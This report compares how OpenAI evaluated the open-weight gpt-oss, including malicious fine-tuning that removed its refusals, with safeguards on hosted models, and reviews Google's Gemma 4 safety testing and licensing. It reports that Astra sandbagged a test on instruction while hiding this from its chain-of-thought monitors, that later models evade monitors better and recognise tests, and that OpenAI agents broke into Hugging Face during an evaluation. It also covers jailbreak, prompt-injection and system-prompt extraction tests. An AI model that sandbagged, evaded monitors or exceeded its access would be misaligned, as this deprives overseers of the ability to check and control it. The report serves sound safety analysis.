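OpenAI expected the worst cyber harm to come from skilled attackers who use AI to run more operations at once. The researchers therefore tested whether the model could carry out attacks itself, with a computer terminal and standard security-testing tools. They trained it on 264 capture-the-flag exercises and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. Many solutions to these exercises are online, so they blocked the websites that carried them. They saw no sign of cheating.

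The researchers also used five cyber ranges, which are imitation networks where a model has to chain several steps to reach a goal. Four are easy and one is of medium difficulty, and all are simpler than a real company's network. The researchers had no human scores for these tests but expected a professional to complete every range and most of the exercises.

A model passed an exercise if at least one of twelve attempts succeeded. On the professional exercises, the retrained gpt-oss scored slightly above the original, within the margin of error, and three points below o3. In the cyber ranges, every model scored 0% without help. Wallace and colleagues report some successes when the models received hints, but OpenAI reports none in the model card. The two documents cover slightly different versions of gpt-oss, which may explain the discrepancy.

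The margins of error in these tests are narrower than they should be. The researchers calculated them by resampling the model's attempts at each exercise. This accounts for chance variation between attempts but not for the choice of exercises, and a different set of professional challenges could have given a different score. The researchers also describe the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile as a 95% interval, although it covers only 90% of the results.

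The changes that helped most in biology were of little use in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss had never refused any of the tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its score. The retrained model did not try to use its browser in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most of its failures came from managing time badly, making mistakes with its tools and giving up on promising approaches too early. More practice at cybersecurity did little to correct these general weaknesses.

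The researchers also tried other methods, including training the model on a stronger OpenAI model's successful solutions and letting it choose among several possible next steps, but none added more than four points.

An attacker could also simply let the model try again and again. The researchers estimated how many attempts that would take with the formula

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where pass@k is the share of exercises solved within *k* attempts, *p* is the chance of success on a single attempt, and *α* describes how much repeated attempts help. If *α* is 1, each attempt is independent of the others. If it is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes. With invented values of 5% for *p* and 1 for *α*, twelve attempts would solve 46% of exercises. With *α* at 0.5, they would solve only 16%.

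The researchers fitted the formula to the model's results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve 75% of them. They consider this feasible for a well-funded attacker who privately searches public code for flaws. Hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention. The estimate is a rough extrapolation, because OpenAI normally ran only sixteen attempts per exercise.

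### Why OpenAI left out AI self-improvement

OpenAI's framework has a third category, AI self-improvement, which covers a model's ability to speed up AI research. A model reaches High if it improves on what OpenAI's researchers had in 2024 by as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune gpt-oss to raise this ability. They considered it far below High and thought some additional training was unlikely to change that, because OpenAI had already trained the model on many software and research tasks.

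OpenAI tested the original gpt-oss model and the version without refusals. The original solved 62.4% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to repair real software, while o4-mini, a small hosted OpenAI model, solved 68.1%. Neither o4-mini nor o3 had reached OpenAI's High capability threshold.

The cybersecurity results give some indirect support to the decision to leave this category out, though no fine-tuning experiment supports it directly. Like this category, cybersecurity depends on working through long tasks with tools, and the extra training barely helped there.

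### From the test results to the release

OpenAI first tested gpt-oss-120b in the form it planned to release. The model did not reach the company's "indicative thresholds" for High capability in any of the three categories. After reviewing the results of the malicious fine-tuning tests, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also placed the fine-tuned versions below High.

Much of the case for this conclusion depends on o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and the retrained gpt-oss generally scored no better than o3, so it was probably below High too. The comparison was fairly cautious, since gpt-oss had received specialist training for the tests and o3 had not. But the argument holds only if the tests measure what makes a model dangerous and OpenAI was right about o3.

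There was more room for error in cybersecurity than in biology. OpenAI considered o3 well below High in cybersecurity. In biology, it had just begun to treat ChatGPT agent, one of its hosted products, as High. According to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, o3 was close to the biology threshold.

OpenAI also assessed marginal risk, meaning whether publishing gpt-oss would significantly increase the biological abilities of open-weight models in general. The framework did not require this assessment for a model below High, but Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than it had in earlier OpenAI releases because the company could do so little about gpt-oss after publishing it.

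OpenAI at first compared the retrained gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that gpt-oss generally performed better. When two other companies released Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking during the testing, OpenAI added those models to the comparison. It concluded, partly because of these additions, that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art.

OpenAI stated the result in a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker claim is that, on most of the tests, some existing open-weight model scored at or near the level gpt-oss reached before retraining. The stronger claim is that existing models came near the level gpt-oss reached after retraining. The table clearly supports the stronger claim for tacit knowledge and Gryphon Free Response. For ProtocolQA, it depends on whether a 4.4-point gap counts as near, and for TroubleshootingBench the claim is hard to defend.

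The comparison probably exaggerates the lead of gpt-oss, because the researchers did not retrain the Chinese models or give them browsers, and an attacker could do both. But it may understate what gpt-oss added, because the researchers compared only test scores, and a model that is easier to run or retrain can help more people even if its scores are the same. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

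The researchers were careful to describe their experiment as only one factor in the release, writing in August 2025 that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". They ended the abstract differently in the version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, writing that the results led them to believe the release would cause only limited new harm.

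### The outside review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method before it finished the experiments. It gave them an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data, and results from an earlier trial of MFT on o4-mini. The reviewers also had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers.

METR describes its task as deliberately narrow. It could recommend only additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities. Each recommendation had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and something OpenAI could carry out within 14 working days. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights.

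METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve its published account. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the early draft and the published paper. The removed passage concerned OpenAI's criteria for High, the subject METR was least satisfied with.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. For the biology tests, OpenAI added the training data on faulty laboratory procedures, replaced an outdated virology test, and created TroubleshootingBench so that it would have a troubleshooting test with material not already on the internet. It also tried stronger supporting software in the cybersecurity tests.

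OpenAI declined three of the highly urgent recommendations:

- One was to let the model make several attempts and pick the best in all the evaluations. OpenAI had done this in some of them and expected little benefit from repeating the rest.
- Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because none of its other tests gave the same information.
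- The third was to work out how far open-weight models could fill the gaps left when hosted models refuse. OpenAI replied that hosted models hardly ever refused the harmless questions in most of its tests, so the calculation would reveal little about real malicious tasks.

The last reply is reasonable up to a point, but it also reveals a weakness in the tests. If hosted models answer nearly all the questions, the tests cannot measure how much an attacker gains from a model that never refuses.

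METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. It judged that OpenAI had implemented five of those six and partly addressed the other. METR listed eight of the 17 as implemented in its table, but says that OpenAI counted nine. The difference may be the recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed. OpenAI followed five of METR's seven recommendations on drawing out the model's abilities, but only two of its six suggestions for additional tests.

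Some of METR's urgent recommendations concerned ProtocolQA. According to METR, o3 had outscored the experts on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. A model that passed ProtocolQA as well might have counted as High, so mistakes in that test could have changed the outcome. An earlier version had overestimated the models' scores, and OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. On the corrected test, the retrained gpt-oss scored 28.2%, about half the experts' 54%.

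METR's remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgement, considering test results, possible threats and the available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far gpt-oss was from High, although they can see how far it fell short of human experts.

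### Stronger attackers and later tools

Wallace said the tests aimed for a rough "upper bound" on the harm that attackers could do, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In the model card, however, OpenAI writes that the cybersecurity results probably represent lower bounds on what the model can do. Both descriptions can be right, because the tests give a plausible upper limit only for attackers with no better data and methods than OpenAI had in the summer of 2025.

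Wallace and colleagues name several improvements that they did not try. Their training data was fairly small and did not fully cover some areas, such as unknown flaws in real software. They used simple supporting software, although other researchers had got better results by dividing a job among several AI agents. They also did not train the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. Many dangerous tasks depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, so an attacker who did this might gain more than the researchers did with reinforcement learning.

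Someone could make gpt-oss more dangerous without intending harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains a model for its own work and then publishes the new weights. Someone with far less money could then download that version and misuse it. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider this case, and METR regards it as outside the threat OpenAI tested for.

The choice of tests also limits the conclusion. The biology tests are written questions, and a good answer does not show that a beginner could follow it in a laboratory. The models scored more than three times as high as the experts on Gryphon Free Response, but OpenAI rated none of its own models High on that evidence alone. When every model scores 0% on the cyber ranges, the result shows that none is close to succeeding, but not which is closest or whether the retraining made any progress.

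The results also become dated as other models improve. OpenAI's scores on capture-the-flag exercises rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Slashdot's *New OpenAI Models Likely Pose 'High' Cybersecurity Risk, Company Says*, which quotes Axios. These hosted models' scores do not mean that gpt-oss has become more capable, but attackers could use newer models to write training data for gpt-oss or to help run it. The researchers had tried training gpt-oss on a stronger model's output without success, but a much stronger model might give a different result.

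However, an attacker now has less reason to choose gpt-oss, because much more capable open-weight models are available. Later open-weight models have probably added more risk than gpt-oss did in August 2025. Because small increases in risk can add up, Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider the absolute risk of each release as well as the marginal risk.

Wallace and colleagues published the method partly so that other developers could use it. Meta's 2026 framework provides for a similar test. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. Malicious fine-tuning can help a developer notice when that happens, but it does not make the model safer to publish. To make publishing safer, they suggest that developers look for ways to prevent users from training a model for certain tasks.

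## OpenAI's hosted models beside gpt-oss

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests about as reliably as o4-mini, a small hosted model from the same year. The hosted models differ from gpt-oss mainly in the filters, monitoring and identity checks that OpenAI runs on its own servers. These differences have grown since August 2025 because OpenAI has added safeguards to its hosted models as they became more dangerous, while the published gpt-oss weights have stayed the same.

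### Two releases in the summer of 2025

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a hosted product that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice make a biological weapon, but as a precaution it treated the agent as High in biology. Less than three weeks later it released gpt-oss, which it rated below High. OpenAI took the same precautionary approach in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

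OpenAI can give a hosted product a precautionary High rating and still sell it with more safeguards. The same rating would probably have kept gpt-oss from being published, so OpenAI had a reason to prefer a lower one. The malicious fine-tuning tests support the lower rating, and OpenAI adds that a text-only model is of limited use for laboratory work that depends on sight. But it is unclear whether OpenAI held both products to the same standard of proof. Concluding that a High rating can't be ruled out takes much less evidence than concluding that a model is High.

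On 11 July 2025 Sam Altman postponed the release of gpt-oss, saying OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He pointed out that OpenAI could not take the weights back once it had released them. Aidan Clark, who led the work on the open model, said its capabilities were excellent but that OpenAI had a high bar for an open release. The delay also gave OpenAI time to include Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, both released that July, in its assessment of marginal risk.

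### Refusals

After the initial training run, OpenAI trained gpt-oss much as it had trained o4-mini. It taught gpt-oss to reason about written safety rules before answering. It also reused filters from GPT-4o, an older hosted model, to remove hazardous material from the training data.

On OpenAI's standard tests of forbidden requests, both sizes of gpt-oss generally scored within one or two points of o4-mini. They tended to do better than o4-mini on a harder set of long conversations, and about as well against known jailbreaks. These results show no sign that OpenAI put less effort into refusals because it was going to publish the weights.

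gpt-oss was weaker at following the right person's instructions. OpenAI trains its models to put the operator's system message above instructions from the developer of an app, and both above the user's. In one test, the system message tells the model to keep a password secret and the user tries to get it. Both gpt-oss models generally did worse than o4-mini on such tests, and OpenAI does not know why. A company that hosts gpt-oss and writes its safety rules in the system message therefore gets less protection than OpenAI gets from the same method with o4-mini.

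gpt-oss-120b also makes more factual mistakes. It gave wrong answers to 49% of a set of questions about people, against 36% for o4-mini. OpenAI expected this because smaller models know less about the world, so the difference has more to do with capability than with access.

OpenAI's hosted models have since become better at refusing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material such as a web page), up from 96.23%. OpenAI also ran its main jailbreak tests on Astra without the filters it uses in production. The gains in those tests therefore come from the model's weights, and a downloaded copy would keep them until someone trained them away.

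Another of Astra's protections is partly in the weights and partly on the server. OpenAI trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. The trained behaviour would be copied with the weights, but OpenAI decides which users to flag, and people running their own copies would have no reason to flag themselves.

### Filters and monitoring

OpenAI warned companies building on gpt-oss that they might need extra safeguards to match the protections around its hosted models. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, says the protections for GPT-5.6 (2026) include classifiers that read the model's internal signals while it writes. If the signals suggest harmful content, the system pauses the answer until a separate check determines whether to continue. A fast filter also looks for conversations about biology or cybersecurity and passes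 them to a slower model, which can block a response. OpenAI says other automated systems look for unsafe patterns across several conversations.

OpenAI also keeps looking for jailbreaks after release. NeuralTrust reports that the automated search for GPT-5.6 used computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. The H100 chips used to train gpt-oss are roughly two to three times as fast, so the search took perhaps a tenth to a sixth as much computing as training gpt-oss-120b. Any company hosting gpt-oss could run a similar search and filter content with gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's open-weight classification model, but each would have to pay for its own system.

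With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added monitoring for harmful actions that no user has asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI now monitors it whenever it uses tools for any customer, at what the company calls "significant compute cost". Even a well-meaning person who ran an equally capable model at home would lack this protection unless they built it themselves.

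### Access by identity

Strict refusals hinder security staff, who have to study attacks to prevent them. Many had complained of high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI responded with Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users models that refuse less. It has two tiers, Blue for general defensive work and Red for advanced testing and research into security flaws.

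The table shows what each tier allowed at the end of November 2026, according to OpenAI.

| Hosted model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | standard safeguards | fewer refusals | fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | standard safeguards | standard, except for users in an organisation approved for Red | fewer refusals |
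| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | standard safeguards | standard safeguards | fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | no access | no access | fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | no access | no access | fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Individuals can apply for Blue if they are at least 18, but only organisations can apply for Red. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen security more widely. Approved users may not resell their access or build it into products for customers, and they have to switch on the reduced refusals. Organisations approved for GPT-6 Cyber must also connect from agreed network addresses. OpenAI says that neither a purchase nor a contract guarantees access.

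GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95% of advanced cybersecurity requests in OpenAI's own tests, while the standard GPT-5.6 Sol refused far more of them, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. OpenAI also reserves GPT-5.6's most sensitive biological capabilities for trusted users.

Two weeks after limiting GPT-6 Cyber to vetted teams, OpenAI put the GPT-6.2 models, which have comparable abilities, on general sale. Its standard safeguards still apply to anyone without approval for Red. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* overlooks these safeguards when it argues that GPT-6.2 undid the restrictions and concludes that banks must assume attackers have the same tools as defenders. The argument does show how much now depends on the safeguards. According to thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which quotes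 the system card at length, OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak in some respects and adjusted their refusals before release.

OpenAI cannot run a programme like Daybreak for gpt-oss, so it had to choose one set of refusals for all users. The model refused none of the cybersecurity test tasks, so the main protection in that area was its limited hacking ability.

### Fine-tuning and withdrawal

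When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, the customer uploads examples, but the provider runs the training and keeps the new weights. The provider can therefore reject the examples, test the resulting model or shut it down. When OpenAI first offered fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo, in August 2023, it said that it screened the training data for unsafe material. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI lets customers fine-tune its current flagship models.

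Users of gpt-oss need no such approval, and some may make the model safer. OpenAI suggests that developers train it to resist the jailbreaks they come across.

OpenAI can withdraw a hosted model even from customers it trusts. It has closed GPT-5.5 Cyber to new users and will remove it from the API on 1 February 2027. It can also decide not to release a model. CityNews' *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that it did so in September 2026 after its researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI could withhold gpt-oss only until it published the weights.

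### What outsiders can examine

A reasoning model works through a problem in a written chain of thought before it answers. Users of gpt-oss can read the full chain of thought, but OpenAI hides it in its hosted models and usually shows a summary instead. When OpenAI introduced this practice with its o1 model in September 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons, since rivals could train their own models on the full text.

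OpenAI did not train gpt-oss's chain of thought to look acceptable, because its earlier research had found that a model punished for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and still misbehave. As a result, the reasoning can contain invented facts or language that breaks OpenAI's rules, so OpenAI tells developers to filter or summarise it before showing it to users.

Researchers have good reason to want to study the full chains of thought, because OpenAI relies partly on them to catch misbehaviour and this method is becoming less reliable. Astra controls what it writes in its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test deliberately and hide this from the monitors, it could do so undetected. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading the monitors. Outside researchers can use gpt-oss to study the general problem, but findings from such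 a weak model may not hold for Astra.

Outsiders test the hosted models, but only on OpenAI's terms if they want more than ordinary access. OpenAI's own biology tests of GPT-6.2 showed slightly worse results on some questions and slightly better results on others. Sequitur Research, an outside group, found large improvements, while SecureBio found mixed results. Other scientists cannot settle the disagreement by removing the model's refusals and repeating the tests, as they could with gpt-oss. With gpt-oss, they can also keep the same copy for years and check old results against it.

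OpenAI presented gpt-oss, which users can run on their own machines, as an option for governments and institutions whose data must stay under local control, according to BrainAI Pro's *Open Weights and AI for All* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI also expects open models to be useful for health care in places where privacy and cost are obstacles. On HealthBench, a test based on realistic health conversations, gpt-oss-120b did nearly as well as o3.

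### What it would take to publish an Astra

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI. On 3 September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at Critical. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI set out shortly before the release:

- It can find unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
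- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November. Both are rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released with a High rating in AI self-improvement.

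OpenAI sells the models despite these ratings. ChatGPT Plus subscribers can use GPT-6.2 Astra, and API customers pay $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to the Russian-language site InfoCity. But most of the safeguards that allow OpenAI to sell the models depend on it keeping the weights private.

OpenAI applies safeguards to Astra even inside the company. It encrypts the saved copies of the weights, limits which staff can access them, and required Astra-based models to pass alignment tests before internal use. When Astra uses tools, a monitoring system can alert staff, who can stop the job. If OpenAI published the weights, outsiders could use the model with fewer restrictions than OpenAI's own employees face.

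OpenAI would find it hard to publish GPT-6.2 Astra's weights even if it could permanently remove the model's knowledge of hacking and biology. The model would still be rated High in AI self-improvement, and OpenAI's framework requires strict security for the weights at that level too. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and a model that does so may behave better in tests than in use. OpenAI can watch for this in a hosted model after release, but it would have to rely on the tests before publishing weights.

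OpenAI's rules seem to limit a new open-weight model to abilities below High, unless the company rewrites the framework or invokes its clause on rivals' releases. Such a model would be less capable in cybersecurity than even GPT-5.6 Sol.

### A successor to gpt-oss

gpt-oss still seems to have no general-purpose successor. The recent documents listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page in autumn 2026 cover hosted models and specialised tools. The list is only partial, but a new gpt-oss would probably have attracted a good deal of attention.

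OpenAI does not seem to have announced plans for another open-weight release after gpt-oss. When it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, Altman said he wanted to get AI "into the hands of the most people possible" and hoped the release would make new kinds of research possible, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI argued at the time that open and closed models complement each other, but neither statement committed the company to another release.

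Users are still asking OpenAI to open source more models. In *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user proposed a model with 48 billion weights, distilled from GPT-5.5. The framework's exemption for distilled models would not apply if GPT-5.5 was rated High in any category, as GPT-5.6 Sol was in cybersecurity. OpenAI would then have to assess the smaller model separately.

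Meanwhile, gpt-oss is becoming less useful. Its built-in knowledge ends in June 2024, so by November 2026 it was more than two years out of date.

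## Google's Gemma beside Gemini

Google claims that Gemma 4, its current generation of open-weight models, undergoes the same safety evaluations as Gemini. Google published a detailed severe-risk report for Gemini 3 Pro, a hosted model from the generation whose research went into Gemma 4, but its Gemma 4 documents contain no such results. Gemma 4 is weaker than Gemini 3 Pro, which may justify lighter testing, but the documents don't include the figures that would show this.

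### What Google tested in Gemini 3 Pro

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four areas of severe risk: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In each area, Google compared Gemini 3 Pro with a capability threshold that the framework calls a Critical Capability Level. Google also sets lower alert thresholds, which warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next assessment. It ran exploratory tests for misalignment as well, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

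| Area | Main result for Gemini 3 Pro | Alert threshold | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | accurate answers, but too little new or detailed information to help attackers significantly | not reached | not reached |
| Cyberattacks | 11 of 12 hard exercises, 0 of 13 full attacks | reached | not reached |
| Harmful manipulation | more persuasive than flashcards, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro | not reached | not reached |
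| AI research | overall score well below the alert threshold | not reached | not reached |
| Misalignment (exploratory) | 3 of 11 tests of situational awareness, 1 of 4 tests of stealth | – | not reached |

The twelve hard cyber exercises each test one step of an attack, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Gemini 2.5 models had solved six of them, and Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven. Gemini 3 Pro found unintended shortcuts in two of the eleven, but Google counted both because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them without the shortcuts. Google allowed 75 attempts at each exercise and counted one success as a pass. It also gave Gemini 3 Pro better tools than earlier models had, so the rise from six to eleven is partly due to more generous testing. The thirteen newer exercises require a model to carry out several stages of an attack in sequence. Gemini 3 Pro finished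 none of them, and Google relied on this result to place it below the critical level.

Google tested the model for CBRN weapons risks with multiple-choice and open questions, and asked experts to try to extract dangerous help from it. Outside testers found that the model saved time for technically trained people but gave those with less training little help and sometimes made things worse for them. Google also considered early results from a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices used either AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or only the internet. Google does not give the trial's figures.

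The CBRN result depends partly on a change in Google's method. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold, and Google could not at first rule out that it had also reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on one set of biology questions and about the same on another, but did not reach the alert threshold. By then Google was using version 3 of its framework, which it considers better calibrated to real-world harm. Google kept its CBRN safeguards as a precaution.

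Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro by the time Gemma 4 came out. That model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary on a site that tracks companies' terms and policies.

### What Google published about Gemma 4

Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026 and published the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) in July. Most of the report concerns the models' design and their scores on ordinary benchmarks. In the safety section, Google lists five kinds of content that its policies are meant to prevent:

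- child sexual abuse material
- dangerous content, such as encouragement of suicide or instructions for causing real-world harm
- sexually explicit content
- hate speech
- harassment

Google reports "minimal policy violations" across all sizes of Gemma 4, and major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category. It gives no numbers, so readers cannot tell how many violations count as minimal or how badly Gemma 3 did. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemma 4 describes the results in nearly the same words. NVIDIA's own card for the largest Gemma 4 model lists the testing data as "Undisclosed".

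Google's two documents report no results for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or AI research, and neither compares Gemma 4 with a Critical Capability Level. The dangerous content category might include requests about weapons, but the model's responses to them would show whether it refuses rather than what it is able to do.

Google mentions its Frontier Safety Framework once in the technical report, saying it balances "development speed with targeted safety testing" while upholding the framework's commitments. It cites the original 2024 announcement, although version 3.0 was in force when Gemma 4 came out and version 3.1 followed two weeks later, according to Google DeepMind's list of versions. Because version 3.1 covers only frontier models, Google could uphold it without testing Gemma for severe risks. In July 2026, the only safety report on the page with that list was for Gemini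 3 Pro.

### How far the claim of equal treatment holds

Google makes two different claims about treating Gemma like its closed models. In the model card and technical report, it says that Gemma 4 undergoes "the same rigorous safety evaluations" as Gemini. On its product page, Google DeepMind says that the models undergo the same "infrastructure security protocols" as its proprietary models. Good infrastructure security can assure a business customer that nobody tampered with the files before release, but it does not show how Gemma would respond to a dangerous request, and it cannot keep the weights from an attacker once Google has published them.

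The claim about safety evaluations could mean that Google tests Gemma and Gemini for the same kinds of harmful content. This reading fits the documents best, because the five categories come from policies that Google applies to its generative models in general. The claim may well be true in this sense, but it leaves out the severe risks that take up most of the Gemini 3 Pro report. Google may also have run the severe-risk tests on Gemma 4 without publishing the results, though its phrase "targeted safety testing" makes that less likely.

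Google ran all of Gemma 4's safety tests without filters, which suits an open-weight model. Google offers a separate classifier, ShieldGemma, to developers who want one. Outside groups tested Gemini 3 Pro in all the main risk areas, but Google mentions only its internal safety teams in connection with Gemma 4.

Google also promises in the technical report to monitor how people use Gemma. It can look at altered versions that people publish, and it invites users to report misuse. Google reassesses a Gemini model's risks if a later version has meaningful new abilities, until it retires or replaces the model. It cannot do the same for copies of Gemma that people alter privately.

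The available information about training data does not establish whether Google made Gemma 4 safer before release. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which EU rules require, states that Gemma 4 is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. Gemini 3 Pro's test results therefore do not come from a larger version of the same weights.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, gave that summary a C for both transparency and usefulness. The group found that it barely differed from the summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family. The section on public data sources scored just 7% for transparency, because Google named broad sectors such as education and law when it should have listed large datasets. Google says in the model card that it removed child sexual abuse material and some personal information, and filtered for quality and safety,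 but it doesn't mention removing material on weapons or hacking.

### Retraining by an attacker

Google does not describe any test, for either Gemma or Gemini, in which its staff fine-tuned the model as an attacker would. This is the most important omission for Gemma 4, because anyone can retrain it. The omission matters less for Gemini 3 Pro, since attackers do not have its weights.

The finding of minimal policy violations applies to Gemma 4 as Google trained it. If an attacker removed its refusals, it might score much higher on questions about biological threats, as gpt-oss did, or it might lack the knowledge to give useful answers. Google's published results do not show which would happen.

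An attacker may not have to remove Gemma's refusals, because Google also publishes pre-trained versions of Gemma 4 that have not yet been trained to follow instructions or to refuse some of them. These versions are harder to use as they are, but an attacker with some experience could train one to follow instructions without training it to refuse. Researchers and companies have good reason to want them, because they are a cleaner starting point for specialised models. The pre-trained version of the largest model had about 803,000 downloads from Hugging Face in one month.

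Google could have tested Gemma 4 with a smaller version of the malicious fine-tuning method that OpenAI had described eight months before the model came out. Even a negative result would have shown developers how much Gemma's safety depends on its refusals.

### From Gemma's own licence to Apache 2.0

Google released the first three generations of Gemma, from February 2024 to March 2025, under its own licence, according to the encyclopedia article *Gemma (language model)*. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* forbade the uses listed in a separate Prohibited Use Policy. People could publish modified versions under additional terms, provided these did not conflict with Google's. Google also reserved the right to end a user's access, according to TechWyse's *Google DeepMind Releases Gemma 4 Open Models Under Apache 2.0 License*.

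If someone used a downloaded copy of Gemma 3 to write scam emails, Google could end that person's permission to use the model and sue for breach of the terms. But it would first have to learn about the emails, connect them to Gemma and find the sender. Ending the permission would not stop the downloaded copy from running, because Google could actually cut off access only where it or a cooperative company controlled the server.

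The old terms probably had more effect on established businesses. A company with a legal department would hesitate to build a forbidden product, and a site hosting a modified Gemma might remove it after a complaint. But honest companies also had to worry that Google might change the terms or interpret them strictly. Google keeps an archive of earlier versions, so it had revised the terms at least once.

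Google released all of Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows people to use, change and redistribute the models and, according to Techzine, requires little more than an attribution notice. The licence has no list of forbidden uses, and Google cannot revoke it from anyone who follows its conditions. Using Gemma 4 to write scam emails would still be illegal, but it would not breach the licence. Google could object if someone published a copy without the required notices.

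The rules for Gemma depend on where it runs, and Google still applies use restrictions when it hosts the model itself. In the Google developer forum thread *GEMMA API. Important question*, a user called Dawid_M asked what he was allowed to build with Gemma. He was told that Google's API terms and Prohibited Use Policy applied because he was using the model through Google AI Studio and had not downloaded the weights.

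| Form of access | Terms | What Google can do about harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded Gemma 3 | Gemma's own terms and the Prohibited Use Policy | withdraw permission or sue, if it can identify the user |
| Downloaded Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | nothing under the licence |
| Gemma 4 through Google's API | API terms and the Prohibited Use Policy | block the user's access |

Google presented Apache 2.0 as an industry standard with well-understood terms for modifying and reusing the models. Engadget's *Google releases Gemma 4, a family of open models* also quotes Google's promise to users of "complete control over your data, infrastructure and models". These are mainly reasons for businesses and governments to adopt Gemma. OpenAI had already used the same licence for gpt-oss, so Google may also have wanted to keep up with a competitor.

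Anyone could download Gemma's weights before and after Google dropped its licence restrictions, so open access cannot explain the decision. Competition for users is a more likely explanation. The loss for safety was probably small, because the people most likely to cause serious harm were the least likely to obey a licence. But Google gave up a legal claim against companies that openly sell harmful products built on Gemma.

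### The withdrawal from AI Studio

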